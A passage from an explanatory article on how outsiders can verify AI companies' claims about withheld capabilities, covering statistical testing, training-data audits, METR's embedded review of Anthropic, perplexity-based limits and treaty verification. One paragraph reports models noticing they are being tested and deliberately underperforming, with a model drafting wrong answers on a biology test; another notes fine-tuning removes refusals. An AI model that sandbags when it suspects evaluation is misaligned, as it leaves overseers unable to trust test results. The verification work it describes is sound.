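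The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows in advance exactly what data the model will produce as it practises. It therefore can't confirm that Anthropic left hacking tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. An auditor would have to inspect the training tasks and talk to the people who ran them to confirm that.

Few companies would willingly give an outsider their data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. They present the whole method as an opening proposal and do not prove that it is secure. Even a perfect record would show only what the model trained on. Opus 5 got much better at hacking without training on hacking tasks, so an auditor who confirms the training data still has to test the model.

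### Telling ignorance from refusal

Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't tell why it fails. The model may be unable to answer, it may be able to answer but refuse, or a classifier may have sent the request to an older model. When Fable 5 was secretly giving worse help with building AI systems, a tester could easily have mistaken the restriction for a lack of skill.

A single success disproves the claim that a model can't do something, but failures can only limit how often it succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

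chance that *n* attempts all fail = (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance that it fails 300 times in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no success in 300 attempts can therefore put the success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. A 1% success rate could still be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat, since someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

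The limit also applies only to the tasks and methods the evaluator used. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 did not take full control of any of about 830 targets in the OSS-Fuzz collection, which by the same formula would put its success rate below 0.4%. But it wrote 22 full exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox, a rate of nearly 9%. Someone who had seen only the OSS-Fuzz result might have concluded that Opus 4.8 couldn't write exploits.

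Evaluators learn more if they can fine-tune the model. A little fine-tuning can remove refusals, so if the model then does the task, it probably already had the capability. The evaluator has to use unrelated text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia, or keep the training short, because enough training on the dangerous subject would teach the model the capability. The most useful result is therefore how much data and computation the model needed before it could do the task.

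Models may also notice that someone is testing them and change their behaviour. In 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, threatened to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet "unlearn" material if it did too well on a test. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* reports that in one version of the experiment, the model mentioned being tested in 33% of its written reasoning. In one case, it drafted several wrong answers to a biology test before deciding it should answer correctly. Models that didn't reason in writing mentioned being tested at most 1% of the time, but that doesn't show they were less likely to notice.

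These results are old, but the problem probably persists, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was in a test more often than earlier models did. If a model holds back whenever it suspects a test, repeating the test 300 times won't help, because every attempt could fail for the same reason. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary work, or fine-tune the model on correct answers to see whether its scores rise unusually fast.

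### Testing what customers can get

It is much easier to check that a capability is withheld from the public than that it was never trained, because the reason the model fails doesn't matter. If Anthropic says that ordinary customers can't use Fable 5.2 to write exploits, a tester can try to do so with an ordinary account. A working exploit would disprove the claim, whether the classifier was too weak or the model failed to refuse. If every attempt fails, the tester has some evidence for the claim, though a better attacker might still succeed.

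But the result can go out of date overnight. For example, tests of Fable 5's biology answers became much less useful once Fable 5.2 switched to a stronger fallback model. If a tester checks once a month, the company could lift a restriction the day after one check and restore it the day before the next without the tester noticing. Frequent tests at irregular times would make this harder to hide.

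An ordinary account also doesn't show what other customers get. A company might give a large customer fewer restrictions without announcing it, or apply stricter rules to the tester, even by accident. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, and someone who sends hundreds of requests for exploits will probably look like an attacker. Testers can reduce this problem by using several accounts, including some with a history of harmless work.

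### Looking inside the company

A customer can't see how a company's staff use its models, or even which models they have. In November 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described three recent models that Anthropic had used but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Employees told METR that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, but they do show that staff were using a model the public knew little about.

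METR reviewed Anthropic for 11 weeks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic let METR interview staff and study internal data to find out whether the company's progress was speeding up and how much AI contributed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, again with a lot of uncertainty.

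The access let METR compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", something outsiders would have missed. METR's figure was also higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

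However, readers can't easily check METR's findings. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts this criticism. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason makes it hard to check for any dangerous capability, because the best evidence that a company has one may also help others build it.

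An earlier review shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely too much on asking staff. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered AI doing AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed employees about how they used the model, but METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Without that access, they would have had less evidence for judging whether the survey's weaknesses mattered.

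In both reviews, METR studied the speed of progress, so neither shows whether Anthropic's staff use a particular dangerous capability. To check that, an evaluator would need a list of every model and snapshot, logs of who used them and for what, and private interviews with staff who might know about anything missing from the logs. The check also depends on exactly what the company has promised. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's new two-week wait applies only to using frontier-advancing models for research on making future models more capable. An evaluator could check the dates in the logs fairly easily, but would have to judge what counts as that kind of research.

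CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR's employees publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to the removals without revealing what was cut.

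The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (how their parts fit together). Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with its competitors. This could matter if a company claimed to have put dangerous knowledge in a removable module and deleted it, because an evaluator would need to know where the module had been. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

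Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little more independent than it is, since a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination. CNA reports that experts worry about companies choosing their own evaluators, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but its research depends on the access and free use of models that AI companies give it. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to publish something that would make it lose that access.

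Most outside evaluators get less access than METR. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised similar embedded evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent evaluations.

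A law could solve part of the problem by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The television station WPXI reports that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests. The evaluators would still need enough access to be useful, and the public would still have to trust them about anything they couldn't publish.

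### A common limit on pretraining

The common limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed are a different kind of restraint, which an outsider might check using a single measurement. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing them on perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. For each token, you take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculate:

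log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is roughly as uncertain as if it always had to choose between two equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that started producing important results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

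Developers could go beyond the limit only after reaching a safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Until then, the limit would hold back every capability that depends on better pretraining, including useful ones. This is closer to postponing a training run than to leaving virology or hacking out of training.

A limit on perplexity wouldn't stop developers from improving a model after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores even though they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and models that reason before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within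 the limit and still train a model to be much better at hacking.

Comparing companies would also be difficult because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, while other companies use different text and divide it into tokens differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that other labs' figures aren't available. An outside examiner would need to test every company's pretrained model on the same fresh text and adjust for the different tokens. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

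Even a perfect measurement of perplexity couldn't show that a model lacks a particular capability, because perplexity is an average over all the text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is about virology, and filtering raises a model's log-perplexity on those tokens from 0.8 to 2.0. Its overall log-perplexity rises by only 0.00012, which is too little to notice. Two models could therefore have almost the same perplexity even if only one has any capability in virology.

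An evaluator could get better evidence by measuring perplexity on virology text alone, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. That would show whether the subject was unfamiliar to the model, but not whether the model could do something dangerous once a user pasted in the relevant papers.

### Agreements between states

Governments may want to check each other's promises too, but they have even stronger reasons to keep their models secret. Choi and colleagues warn that countries developing AI with military uses may not trust each other's claims, which would make it hard to agree on limits. Few governments would give a rival's inspectors the data, code and weights that Choi and colleagues' method requires.

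*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) looks for ways to check compliance while keeping such information confidential. It describes six largely independent approaches that states could combine. One uses security features built into AI processors, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the processors, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. An inspector could then learn whether a large cluster was running a forbidden kind of training without seeing everything on it. However, many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

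These methods suit rules about large training runs better than promises to leave out a capability. Baker and colleagues consider AI work that uses thousands of advanced processors, but restoring a missing capability would probably take far less computation than training the model from scratch. A state could therefore comply with every visible limit on large training runs and still add the capability on a small, unmonitored cluster. Whistleblowers might be the best chance of discovering this.

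### Closed and open-weight models

With a closed model, an outsider can more easily check whether the developer is withholding a capability from the public than whether it left the capability out of training. Anyone with an account can repeatedly test what customers get. Testing the model without its safeguards requires the developer's cooperation, and confirming what data it was trained on requires much more of it.

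It is easier for outsiders to check that a model lacks a capability when its weights are public. Anyone can remove the refusals, fine-tune the model and keep testing it for years as methods improve, and the developer can't change their copy. A promise to withhold a capability that the published weights contain isn't worth checking, because anyone with the weights can undo the restriction.

Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, but a developer can publish the data too. EleutherAI did this for its Pythia models, releasing saved snapshots and the exact order of the data, which let Choi and colleagues try out their prediction test on models they hadn't trained. An open-weight developer that filters its data could do the same. It would lose some commercial secrets, but outsiders could search the data for the material the developer claimed to have removed.

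For both kinds of model, outsiders have the most difficulty checking what the company does internally. If the company leaves a capability out of every model, it can easily keep a promise that its staff won't use that capability, but an evaluator would have to find and test every model to verify this. If the company keeps a capable model and promises that nobody will use it, the evaluator has to monitor that model instead. Releasing a model's weights doesn't remove this problem. A rival could download the model and satisfy itself that it can't write exploits, but still wouldn't know whether the company had an unpublished model that can.
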